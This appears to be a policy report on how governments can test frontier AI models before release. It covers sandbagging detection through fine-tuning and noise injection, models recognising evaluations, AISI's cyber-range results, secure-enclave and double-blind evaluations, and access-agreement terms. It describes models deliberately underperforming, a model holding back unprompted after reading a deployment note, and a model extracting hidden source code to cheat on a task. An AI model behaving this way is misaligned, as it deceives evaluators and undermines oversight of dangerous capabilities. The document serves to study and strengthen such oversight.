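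### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the blue team trained the suspect model, Cedar, repeatedly on a single transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus, had solved a problem from the test. The team then reran the whole test. Cedar's scores rose above the level it had reached with its password, and the team correctly changed its mind.

The same method would have caught Oak. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score on the hacking exercises rose by about 35 points. During the game, the blue team had run out of time to build a training example for those exercises, so it trained Oak on reasoning and programming problems instead. Oak's hacking scores did not improve, and the team dropped its accusation, which was correct.

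Training a model on the wrong task can therefore give false reassurance. Cedar hid many abilities at once, and a science example was enough to improve its hacking as well. But Oak hid a single ability, which was revealed only by an example of that kind of task. A government worried about break-ins to power grids needs an expert or a model that can produce a correct worked example of something close to a break-in.

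False alarms were the other difficulty. Giving Baobab one example raised its score on the science questions by 10 points, and it did the same for the trusted Llama model on some of the reasoning problems. Almost every model's score jumped in tic-tac-toe, some nearly to perfect, because the opponent always made the same moves and the model could copy a winning game. Oak's improvement also overstated how much ability it had been hiding, because its password added only 13 points on the hacking exercises.

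Because removing sandbagging is easier than proving it, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the relevant kind of task before testing them for dangerous abilities. A government that only wants to know how well a model can hack can do the same and use the higher of the scores from before and after training, whatever the reason for the lower one. False alarms about sandbagging matter only if the government wants to accuse someone of it.

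Training a model to answer harmful requests did not work as a substitute. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagging model improved on the tests, and scores generally declined. A variant with its safeguards removed could therefore still be sandbagging, even if it never refuses a request.

The success of single-example training may not carry over to harder cases. A model that holds back for reasons of its own might perform well whenever it recognised training and still underperform elsewhere. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding good attempts, and such a model could avoid making any. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct example to train on. The game also involved only one blue team and ten models, counting the trial round, far too few to estimate how often any method fails.

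### Noise injection

Password-locked models were already a standard research tool by then. Greenblatt and others had shown in 2024 that training on a few good demonstrations recovered the locked abilities, but someone had to write demonstrations for every subject. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that needed no demonstrations. They added small random numbers to a model's weights and ran the test again. This should make an ordinary model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever is holding the score down before it does much harm to the underlying ability.

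Their measure was the improvement ratio,

φ = m/b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any noise level. A model that goes from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5. Ordinary models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14 across the tests, while sandbagging models had ratios from 1.18 to more than 10. A simple classifier that saw only the ratio labelled models it had not met before with 96.2% accuracy.

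Most of those sandbagging models were ordinary models instructed to do badly. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak, the average ratio was only 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were not. In the original study, an ordinary Llama 3 8B had reached 1.14 on a mathematics test. Noise also slightly improved Cedar and Oak's performance when they had the password and were not sandbagging. An improvement under noise may still hint that a model can do better, but it cannot support an accusation of sandbagging.

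### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen engineers programmed engine software to detect emissions tests. A language model might learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial. Taylor and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other work, as evidence that leading models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently.

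Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best on a set of school mathematics problems. Before reaching the problems, the model read a developer's note saying that the company would not deploy it if it did too well. It then underperformed, though nobody had told it to. Adding noise raised its score by up to 52%, compared with 8% when the note said the company would not deploy it if it did badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 had underperformed in an earlier version of the experiment by other researchers.

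These models are all old now, and the note stated the consequences of a good score more plainly than any real test would. The experiment shows that a model can hold back without being told to, but it doesn't measure how often current models do so in government tests.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers who can read this reasoning may see the model write that it seems to be in a test. Counting such remarks gives a minimum for how often the model recognises a test, since it can do so without writing about it. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily lower the model's score, because the model might try harder or look for a way to cheat.

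Cheating has already made one evaluation result hard to interpret. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. Counting them all as successes would overstate the model's ability, and counting them all as failures might understate it, because the model might have been able to complete some of the tasks without cheating.

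A more direct check is to give the model two sets of equally hard tasks, one that is obviously a test and one that looks like ordinary work for a customer. Suppose it completes 40 of 100 in the first set and 60 of 100 in the second. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 200 comparisons. With 20 tasks in each set, the same 20-point gap would arise by chance about one time in five, so a short evaluation could easily miss the effect. The check also fails if the model detects that the second set is a test, and it is hard to write hacking tasks that look like ordinary work.

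### AISI's tests of the Astra models

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) latest cyber tests depended heavily on the conditions it chose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute built as its hardest test to date. The model has to break in and work its way through the network by itself. AISI left a weak route for models to find in earlier networks of this kind, but not in this one.

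GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, the model would have scored 0 out of 12. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half the time. These time limits alone would have made both models look much less dangerous, even if nobody had cheated.

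Some of the other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the company would. The lack of internet access made the test harder, because the models could not download tools or look anything up. The network was also smaller than most companies', which gave the models less to search but fewer ways in.

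The result is therefore strong evidence of GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities but weak evidence of what a member of the public can do with it. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI later said it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for the riskier kinds of hacking help. AISI's runs did not test those safeguards.

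The AI Security Institute says that switching safeguards off for this purpose is common practice. It gave that explanation after a different cyber test, in which a model with internet access reached the software platform GitHub. Testers who bring out a model's full ability also have to keep the model contained.

### What access each method needs

A government needs more than login access to a model to rule out the misleading causes of a low score. The table lists what each method requires.

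| Method | Access it needs | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and tools, longer runs | Time, a computing budget and the developer's advice on setup | An ability that nobody yet knows how to draw out |
| Testing without safeguards | A safeguards-removed variant and an account of how the developer made it | Poor work without any refusal |
| Training on a correct example | Fine-tuning, and an example of the same kind of task | An ability the testers did not train for |
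| Reading the model's reasoning | The full reasoning text, not a summary | Holding back that the model never writes about |
| Probes | The model's internal activity while it works | Sandbagging that leaves no clear trace there |
| Noise injection | Permission to alter the weights, without seeing them | Concealment that the noise does not disrupt |
| Comparison with the developer's scores | The developer's best internal results, with the settings behind them | An ability the developer never tried to measure |

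Developers already provide some of this. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final snapshot, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding software for outside testers, and written answers to questions about risk. METR did not list fine-tuning or internal activity among the things it received. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. CAISI and AISI have no obvious reason to accept less than METR did, and the auditing game results suggest that they should ask for fine-tuning next.

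Fine-tuning and noise injection don't require the developer to hand over the weights. For fine-tuning, the testers could send their training examples to the developer, which would train the model on its own machines and let them test the result. The testers would have to trust the developer to do the training properly, and their examples would reveal what they were looking for. How far each side can limit what it reveals is a separate problem. But a government that never asks for fine-tuning gives up the best known method for recovering a hidden ability.

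Of the items in the table, the developer's own best results take the fewest resources to obtain. If testers had measured 13.3% on the puzzle games and OpenAI had shown them its 38.3%, they would have known at once that something was wrong with their setup. This comparison works less well if the developer prefers a low score and hasn't tried hard for a better one. In the agreement, the company could commit to sharing every score it has recorded on a given kind of task, along with how much time and computing it spent.

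Testers' budgets also limit which methods they can use. Tice and colleagues ran each test at 101 noise levels, with five sets of random numbers at each level, for a total of 505 runs. That is affordable for multiple-choice questions, but AISI's simulated network costs $168 a run, so the same procedure would cost about $85,000 for one model and one method. With its budget of about $15 million, CAISI would have to save the expensive methods for models that do worse than their developer's records or their other abilities suggest.

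### What a low score can support

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's network, but AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different prompts. The number of attempts also matters, because a model with a 22% chance of success per attempt would still fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. A model with only a 10% chance per attempt would have an 88% chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts, and an attacker can usually try again.

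A success is much easier to interpret than a failure. Once testers have ruled out cheating and allowed for any help the model received, one successful break-in shows that the model can break in under those conditions. A failure shows only that these testers didn't get the model to break in with the setup and time they had. AISI made the same point when it called its high scores "a floor, not a ceiling".

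A model's failure at a task becomes better evidence that it lacks the ability as testers rule out other explanations. Suppose a model still can't break into the network after testers have switched off its safeguards, trained it on correct examples of similar break-ins and let it run for as long as a serious attacker would. Suppose also that its reasoning shows steady effort and the developer's own records contain no better result. A government could then reasonably conclude that attackers with similar resources would probably fail with this snapshot. It could not conclude the same about attackers with ten times the budget, or about a kind of attack for which the testers had no training example.

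Even a well-supported low score goes out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games nearly tripled within weeks of the model's release, although OpenAI had changed only the software around it. A government that recorded a low score in March may need to test again in June, even if a matching hash proves that the weights are the same, because someone may have found a better way to use them.

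## How can the weights and the government's tests both stay secret?

The tests that best reveal hidden abilities require more access than customers have. The more access testers get, the more reason the developer has to fear that someone will copy its weights or learn how it built the model. The government fears that the developer will read its classified questions, or that they will end up in the training data for the next model.

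Running every test on the developer's machines protects the weights but exposes the government's tests, and running them on the government's machines does the reverse. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe this in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* as the choice that outside evaluators of high-stakes models have always faced.

### What each side could lose

Someone who steals the weights from a government tester gets the same thing as someone who steals them from the developer. In a 2024 study, RAND Corporation researchers counted 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and advised developers to keep copies on a small number of closely watched systems. Giving a copy to a government goes against that advice. Developers also guard less obvious facts. According to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), even the size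 of the weights file or of the software that serves it can be highly sensitive.

A government has different reasons for keeping its tests secret. A good set of questions about pathogens shows which routes to a weapon the government's experts worry about. Test questions also lose their value once a model has trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had trained on leaked test questions. This can happen by accident, for example if an engineer adds old logs to a training set. If questions from a test of dangerous abilities leak, the developer might train the model to refuse those particular questions, which could make it look safer than it is.

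The weights are easier to protect in one respect because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the testers' connection to the outside carries only 100 kilobytes per second, copying the file takes about 116 days. Copying a thousand test questions of 500 bytes each would take five seconds. Limits on outgoing data therefore help a lot to protect the weights but do almost nothing to protect the tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, likewise argues that existing methods are particularly poor at protecting evaluators' secrets.

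### Managed access to chemical plants

Chemical companies had similar worries about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It allows any member country to demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member country, even an undeclared one. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then inspect the site, which may be a commercial plant that has nothing to do with weapons.

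The convention deals with this through managed access, which means that the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see and do. The rules are in Part X of its Verification Annex, published as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
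- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether banned or controlled chemicals, or their breakdown products, are present
- let inspectors pick a certain number or percentage of buildings at random instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site.

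In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it refuses access to a place or a document, it must try to address the inspectors' concern another way. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep irrelevant material. They must also assess in their report how far the host cooperated and whether they had enough access to do their job, which puts any excessive concealment on record.

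The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can dispute the boundary of the site, but has to let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. While they wait, the inspectors watch the exits and can examine vehicles that leave, but not people or their private cars. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

Traces of a nerve agent can remain in a chemical plant's pipes and soil even after four and a half days, because the plant is hard to clean completely. But a developer could delete a snapshot in minutes, or an employee could carry it out on a disk. AI inspectors working to this timetable would need records that the developer had committed to beforehand, such as hashes in a log. Letting them pick snapshots at random, as the IAEA does with plutonium cans, would help little if only one snapshot mattered.

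The duty to offer alternatives applies to AI much better. A developer that will not let testers train its model could do the training itself with their examples. One that will not show its training data could search the data for terms the testers choose. The testers would still have to decide whether they could answer their question with the substitute, as chemical inspectors do.

No one knows how well managed access works against a determined cheat, because no country has ever asked for a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed in July 2025 that there had been no request since 1997. Members have instead asked for other kinds of mission, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. The organisation's staff cannot open an investigation themselves, as the OPCW (2025) reminded member governments in October.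 Inspectors rehearse challenge inspections, and 13 of them practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia in May 2025.

The right to demand an inspection may have deterred some cheating. Governments may also find the accusation too risky to make, since an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a request in return. Some officials and analysts warned long ago that the provision would lose credibility if nobody used it.

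### The biological weapons protocol

Negotiators failed to agree on anything similar for biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and in 1995 its members began working on a protocol to add one. The draft would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and plants, and would have allowed visits to them and investigations of suspected violations. It also contained managed-access rules to protect companies.

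In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk without catching cheats. American drug companies had lobbied hard against routine visits. The government also wanted to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons.

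Mahley's two complaints were hard to fix together. Giving inspectors more access would have made them more likely to catch a cheat, but also more likely to learn a company's secrets. Chemical inspectors can partly avoid this by testing samples only for listed chemicals. But a drug company's most valuable secret may be the microbe that makes its product, and anyone with a few living cells from a swab can grow as much of it as they want. Model weights present the same difficulty, because one copy is enough to make more.

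### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Physicists working on nuclear disarmament looked for a way to let inspectors confirm that an object is a warhead without seeing the data that proves it. Inspectors need this confirmation before they can verify that a country has dismantled a warhead. A detailed measurement of the object's radiation would provide it, but would also reveal much about the warhead's design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other countries build nuclear weapons, so they cannot show the data to an international inspector.

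An information barrier puts the detector and its computer inside a shielded box that displays only an agreed result, usually a green or red light. Either of two methods can determine which light comes on.

Under the attribute method, the two sides agree on a few properties that the object should have. It might have to contain more than a certain mass of plutonium, and the plutonium might have to be weapons-grade (less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239). Inspectors know the thresholds but never see the measured values. However, a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could also pass the test, even though it isn't a warhead.

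The template method starts with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The equipment records the warhead's radiation pattern and compares later objects with that pattern. This method is harder to fool, but the recorded pattern is a secret that someone has to store, and the inspectors need a reason to believe that the first warhead was real.

In model testing, a pass mark on a hacking test is closely equivalent to an attribute, and the hash of a tested snapshot to a template. The hash is the better template because inspectors can keep it without learning anything useful about the weights. But they still need a reason to believe that the first snapshot was the right one.

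The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the attribute method in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency to confirm that plutonium placed under its monitoring had come from weapons, without learning about the weapons. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that measured a real plutonium weapon component behind an information barrier. The three also drafted a model agreement, but neither country put it into force.

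Britain and Norway tested whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in verification. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and the British playing the inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The inspectors followed it through dismantlement under managed access, using seals and an information barrier that the two countries had designed together.

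Even when both sides designed the equipment together, either could still tamper with the finished box. One common answer is to build several identical boxes. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and another to take apart. The host keeps the box used on the warhead, in case it has stored information about the warhead.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret in the first place. The host fires neutrons through the warhead at a grid of detectors, which count those that get through. Before the test, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count of

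N − nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of neutrons that a genuine warhead would let through to that detector and N is the same for all of them. After the test, every detector should read about N. With N set at 1,000, a detector behind a dense part that lets through 300 neutrons starts at 700, and one behind a lighter part that lets through 850 starts at 150. Both end near 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about either part. If a fake lets through 400 neutrons at the first position, that detector reads about 1,100. Chance alone would usually move the reading by only about 32.

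The host could try to cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. It therefore has to prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly decides which set to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead known to be genuine. A set made to suit the fake has a one in two chance of being used on the genuine warhead, which would expose the cheating. A host that cheats this way five times has about a 3% chance of never being caught.

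A team including Glaser and Goldston later showed experimentally that the method could distinguish different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Neither this method nor any information barrier has been used on warheads under a treaty. New START inspectors could use neutron detectors to confirm a host's declaration that an object was non-nuclear, but that required no secret measurement. The experiments show that the physics works, but not whether two governments that distrust each other would accept the same measuring device.

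### The 2024 enclave pilot

A secure enclave can do a similar job for models, as in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues. In 2024, AISI and Anthropic ran the first trial between a government body and a developer. They worked with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on other people's confidential data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial.

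AISI and Anthropic each set up a server that held its "secret" and a made-up version of it in the same format. A researcher wrote the test code using only the made-up versions. Both organisations read and approved the code, and each could check the attestation of the enclave that would run it. The real model and questions then travelled over encrypted connections to the enclave, which was on Microsoft's cloud and had one NVIDIA H100 chip. The enclave ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

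Neither side risked anything, because Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published years earlier, and AISI supplied five rows from a public biology dataset. The trial therefore mainly showed how two organisations could agree on a computation. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, of which 1 minute and 11 seconds was computing time.

The pilot would also have left some real secrets exposed. The researcher could see the model's full architecture. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read the test code, so only the questions themselves were hidden. They add that in all of OpenMined's deployments up to then, the model's owner could reject any question.

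On 27 March 2026, CAISI and OpenMined signed a research agreement on testing AI systems when the model, data or questions have to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The results are meant to inform voluntary standards and best practices. The announcement gives national security as one possible reason for confidentiality, but it doesn't name a developer or model, or set a date for a trial.

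### Google's double-blind evaluation

In August 2026 Google announced the first test of this kind in which both sides had information to keep secret. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google has never published. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

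The design also dealt with a gap in the 2024 pilot by letting each side hide parts of its code. Hidden code could, however, copy the other side's secrets and send them out. As Trask and colleagues explain, most secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as multiplying matrices, in an order that only its owner knows. The software can check that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other side then knows that the code can't leak anything, without knowing what it does.

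Google did not fully meet this standard. Its model relied on proprietary functions that would have been too much work to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't confirm that the enclave's operating system matched the published source code, because they couldn't rebuild it exactly. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

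These compromises made the evaluators more dependent on Google. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave as safe if the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to conspire against the user. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so it was the party the evaluators most needed to hide their prompts from. This arrangement may be good enough for MLCommons, which mainly wants to keep its benchmark out of training data. A government with classified questions would probably want to use its own machines or another company's cloud, and to have an independent service check the attestation.

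The trial was also small. It used Flash Lite, a light, inexpensive model that Google had released the year before, running on a single H100. The technical report doesn't give the scores or the number of prompts, and most of the people who wrote it work for Google or the other participants. Still, a large developer put real proprietary weights into an enclave with another organisation's secret test, which nobody had done before.

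Using many chips at once brings new risks. The 2024 pilot's team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal facts about the model even if the messages were encrypted. The software around an enclave can also have ordinary faults. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 issues in the enclave system WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI. Eight were serious enough that attackers might have got around the system's privacy protections.

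### Where to run the test

An enclave is one of four main places to test a secret model. The table compares them, assuming that nobody breaks the rules unless otherwise noted.

| Where the test runs | What the developer exposes | What the government exposes | Which tests it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, with testers sending queries from outside | The model's answers | Every prompt | Questions and long tasks, with or without safeguards |
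| Developer's premises, with testers present | Whatever the testers see on site | Prompts, and much of the testers' method | Also fine-tuning and study of the model's internals, if the developer agrees |
| Enclave | The agreed results, and the weights if someone breaks the enclave | The agreed results, and the questions if someone breaks the enclave | Any test whose code both sides approve in advance |
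| Government facility | The weights and the serving software | Very little | Everything, including classified tests and changes to the weights |

Query access is the easiest option to arrange, and a developer can promise not to record the prompts. Google and its evaluators had used such promises for years. But the government cannot confirm that the developer deleted the prompts, and even an honest company may have a system that kept a copy.

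Testing on the developer's premises resembles a managed-access inspection. The developer can keep testers away from unrelated projects, watch what they copy and search their bags. This arrangement also suits exploratory work, because an engineer who knows the system is nearby. It does little to protect classified questions, since the developer controls the machines that process them. Government testers could bring a locked computer for their questions and notes, but they would still have to send each prompt to the developer's model.

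Moving the weights to a government facility lets the government keep its tests private, but the developer then has to trust the government to protect the weights. The computers there don't need an internet connection, so a thief would have to carry the file out of the building, which guards can make difficult. But the government would need enough chips to run the model, people who could operate the developer's software, and better security than many agencies have managed for their own secrets. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received unencrypted frontier weights just to keep its test questions private.

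The party that starts an enclave formally gains only the power to turn it off. But people with physical access to the machine have broken commercial enclaves before, so the government's test questions are at greater risk in the developer's data centre, and the weights are at greater risk in the government's. A data centre run by a third company would reduce both risks if both sides trusted that company more than they trusted each other.

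Developers may worry about having inspectors or their devices near sensitive systems, even if the devices are secure. Baker expects AI companies to have this fear, but notes that countries accepted the same thing in nuclear inspections. Those countries had signed treaties, whereas the agreements discussed here are voluntary.

### Do tight limits defeat deep testing?

Critics argue that restricting access to protect secrets also prevents important tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have too little access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds that a model's answers alone are becoming less reliable evidence as models learn to recognise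 tests.

An information barrier works because the inspectors know in advance exactly what they want to measure. Testers looking for a hidden ability often don't know this, because they choose each new test after seeing the result of the last one. If each new test took as long to approve as the code in the 2024 pilot, approvals alone would take about 45 hours for 100 tests, with both organisations on the call throughout.

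*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes to solve this by standardising what testers can do inside an enclave. The developer would approve an interface once, and testers could then use it to study the model's internal activity as they liked, without seeing the weights. A separate system would control what they took out. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had already described the threats to both sides in remote tests of this depth, and possible safeguards, in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*.

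Controlling what testers take out is harder when they record the model's internal activity than when they need only a simple score. If a model has 80 layers that each produce 6,000 two-byte numbers per token, the record would take up almost a megabyte for one token and nearly 10 gigabytes for 10,000. It could also reveal a lot about how the developer built the model. Testers could avoid exporting it by training their probes inside the enclave and taking out only the probes' scores, which would fit in a few kilobytes.

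Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has shown that some of this is practical. It ran GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, and examined the model's internals with a tool made by AISI. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform, report that the enclave's protection made this work 33% to 38% slower, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary model use. Most of the extra delay arises because the tool stops at each layer to copy out data, so the processor has to send the chips many more separate instructions over an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma think that better software could remove some of this delay.

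As recently as January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concluded that confidential testing needed large efficiency gains before it would work for frontier models. A government that tests a few models a year can tolerate a slowdown of about a third. But GLM-5.1's weights were already public, so Pour Demain did not have to persuade a developer to take any risk.

The design lets testers record and alter a model's internal activity while it runs, but the published list of functions doesn't include fine-tuning, the best known way to recover a hidden ability. In principle, an enclave could train a copy of the model, test it and then delete it. The developer would have to approve the training code as well as the test code, and training would need more memory than running the model.

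The Royal United Services Institute's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, recommends that security concerns not stand in the way of safety-critical evaluation. A government can follow this recommendation more easily if it runs its tests in more than one place. Testers could explore a model with unclassified questions on the developer's premises, where they can change their approach every few minutes, and then run a fixed set of classified questions in an enclave.

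This division fails when the exploration itself is classified. An expert who knows about a secret flaw in power-grid equipment may need to spend days steering a model towards it, and each prompt would reveal part of the secret. An enclave could keep those prompts from the developer only if the developer approved a flexible interface without knowing how the expert would use it. Otherwise the expert has to work in a government facility, and the developer has to trust the government with its weights.

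## What should the agreement say, and what happens when a check fails?

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models on standard benchmarks. Anyone could use it for free, and within days Google had offered it to hundreds of millions of people. Google published no safety report with the model. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said this was because the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow the production launch.

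Reporters then asked whether any government had tested the model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google described its own pre-release tests but did not answer the question about governments. Google's first report on the model, on 16 April, did not mention outside testers, and an update on 28 April mentioned some without naming them. Google eventually told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the public release.

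On 29 August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made in Seoul in 2024. Their open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set dates for its safety reports, and to say who outside the company tested each model and when. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI" (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025).

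Google has a reasonable defence on the timing, because companies promised in the Seoul commitments to assess risks before deployment but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Even *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of that promise. Google's defence is weaker on a separate promise to explain how governments take part in assessing its models, because it took five months to answer a simple question.

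### Deployment, model and change

Google and the lawmakers used different definitions of deployment. An access agreement could settle this by counting a model as deployed once anyone other than the developer's staff, contractors and appointed testers can use it, whatever the developer calls the release. California's SB 53 has a similar definition, but exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. A company could claim that exemption for an "experimental" public release. The agreement also needs separate dates for internal use, release to selected partners and release to the public, because each can begin weeks before the next.

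"Model" is just as hard to define. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro first as "Experimental" and then as "Preview", which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" and that other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks. If an agreement covers "major new models", the developer can decide that a release is minor. A safer agreement would cover every model above a stated level of training compute or measured ability, and identify each one by the hashes of its snapshot and served configuration.

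The agreement should then define a "change" as any difference from those hashes. It can require only a line in a log for trivial changes.

### The main clauses

The developer's declaration comes first. It would list the snapshot offered for testing, any variant with safeguards removed and how the developer made it, every configuration planned for public release, and any stronger or later model that staff already use. A named executive should sign the declaration, so that someone has a personal reason to check that it is complete.

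The developer would then have to give notice of changes. Eight of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied keep public release notes, but only two flag changes that affect safety. The government could receive a private log with set deadlines, such as 24 hours for a new filter and seven days' advance notice for new weights. The developer should release an emergency fix at once and give notice afterward.

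The testers need the right to test the model again after release, both through the developer and through ordinary accounts that the developer can't recognise. Many companies' terms of service could forbid such accounts. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access in July 2025 under a clause on competing products, and that benchmarking was reportedly among Anthropic's concerns. They propose a legal safe harbour for outsiders who test models in good faith. For government testers, the developer could use the agreement to waive the relevant terms.

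The developer should also keep the tested snapshot, with the software needed to run it, for as long as the product is on sale and perhaps a year longer. Storing a one-terabyte file costs about $20 a month at typical cloud prices. The larger expense is keeping suitable chips and an engineer available when the testers want to run the snapshot again.

The agreement has to protect both sides' secrets. The developer would agree not to train on or search the government's prompts, or keep them longer than necessary, and the government would limit who can see the developer's methods. The developer will also want to know whether the government can use a bad result to stop a launch, which is a realistic worry after the export controls on Mythos. A government could not sensibly promise to ignore evidence of a serious danger, but it could promise to show the developer the evidence and hear its reply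 before acting, except in an emergency.

The publication clause should separate the testers' findings from basic facts about how the review was done. Testers may need to keep a method of attack secret until the developer has fixed the flaw, and software researchers commonly allow 90 days for this. There is much less reason to hide which snapshot they tested, on what dates, with what access, and whether they had enough time. Neither side should be able to block publication of those facts.

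The agreement needs a dispute procedure because most failed checks will have innocent causes. An approved update may change a hash, and a statistical test will sometimes raise a false alarm. The developer could have two working days to acknowledge a question and ten to answer it with evidence. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, both sides would repeat the test on the stored snapshot. A small panel of engineers acceptable to both sides would review anything still unexplained.

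### When to test again

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger to replace vague terms such as "material change".

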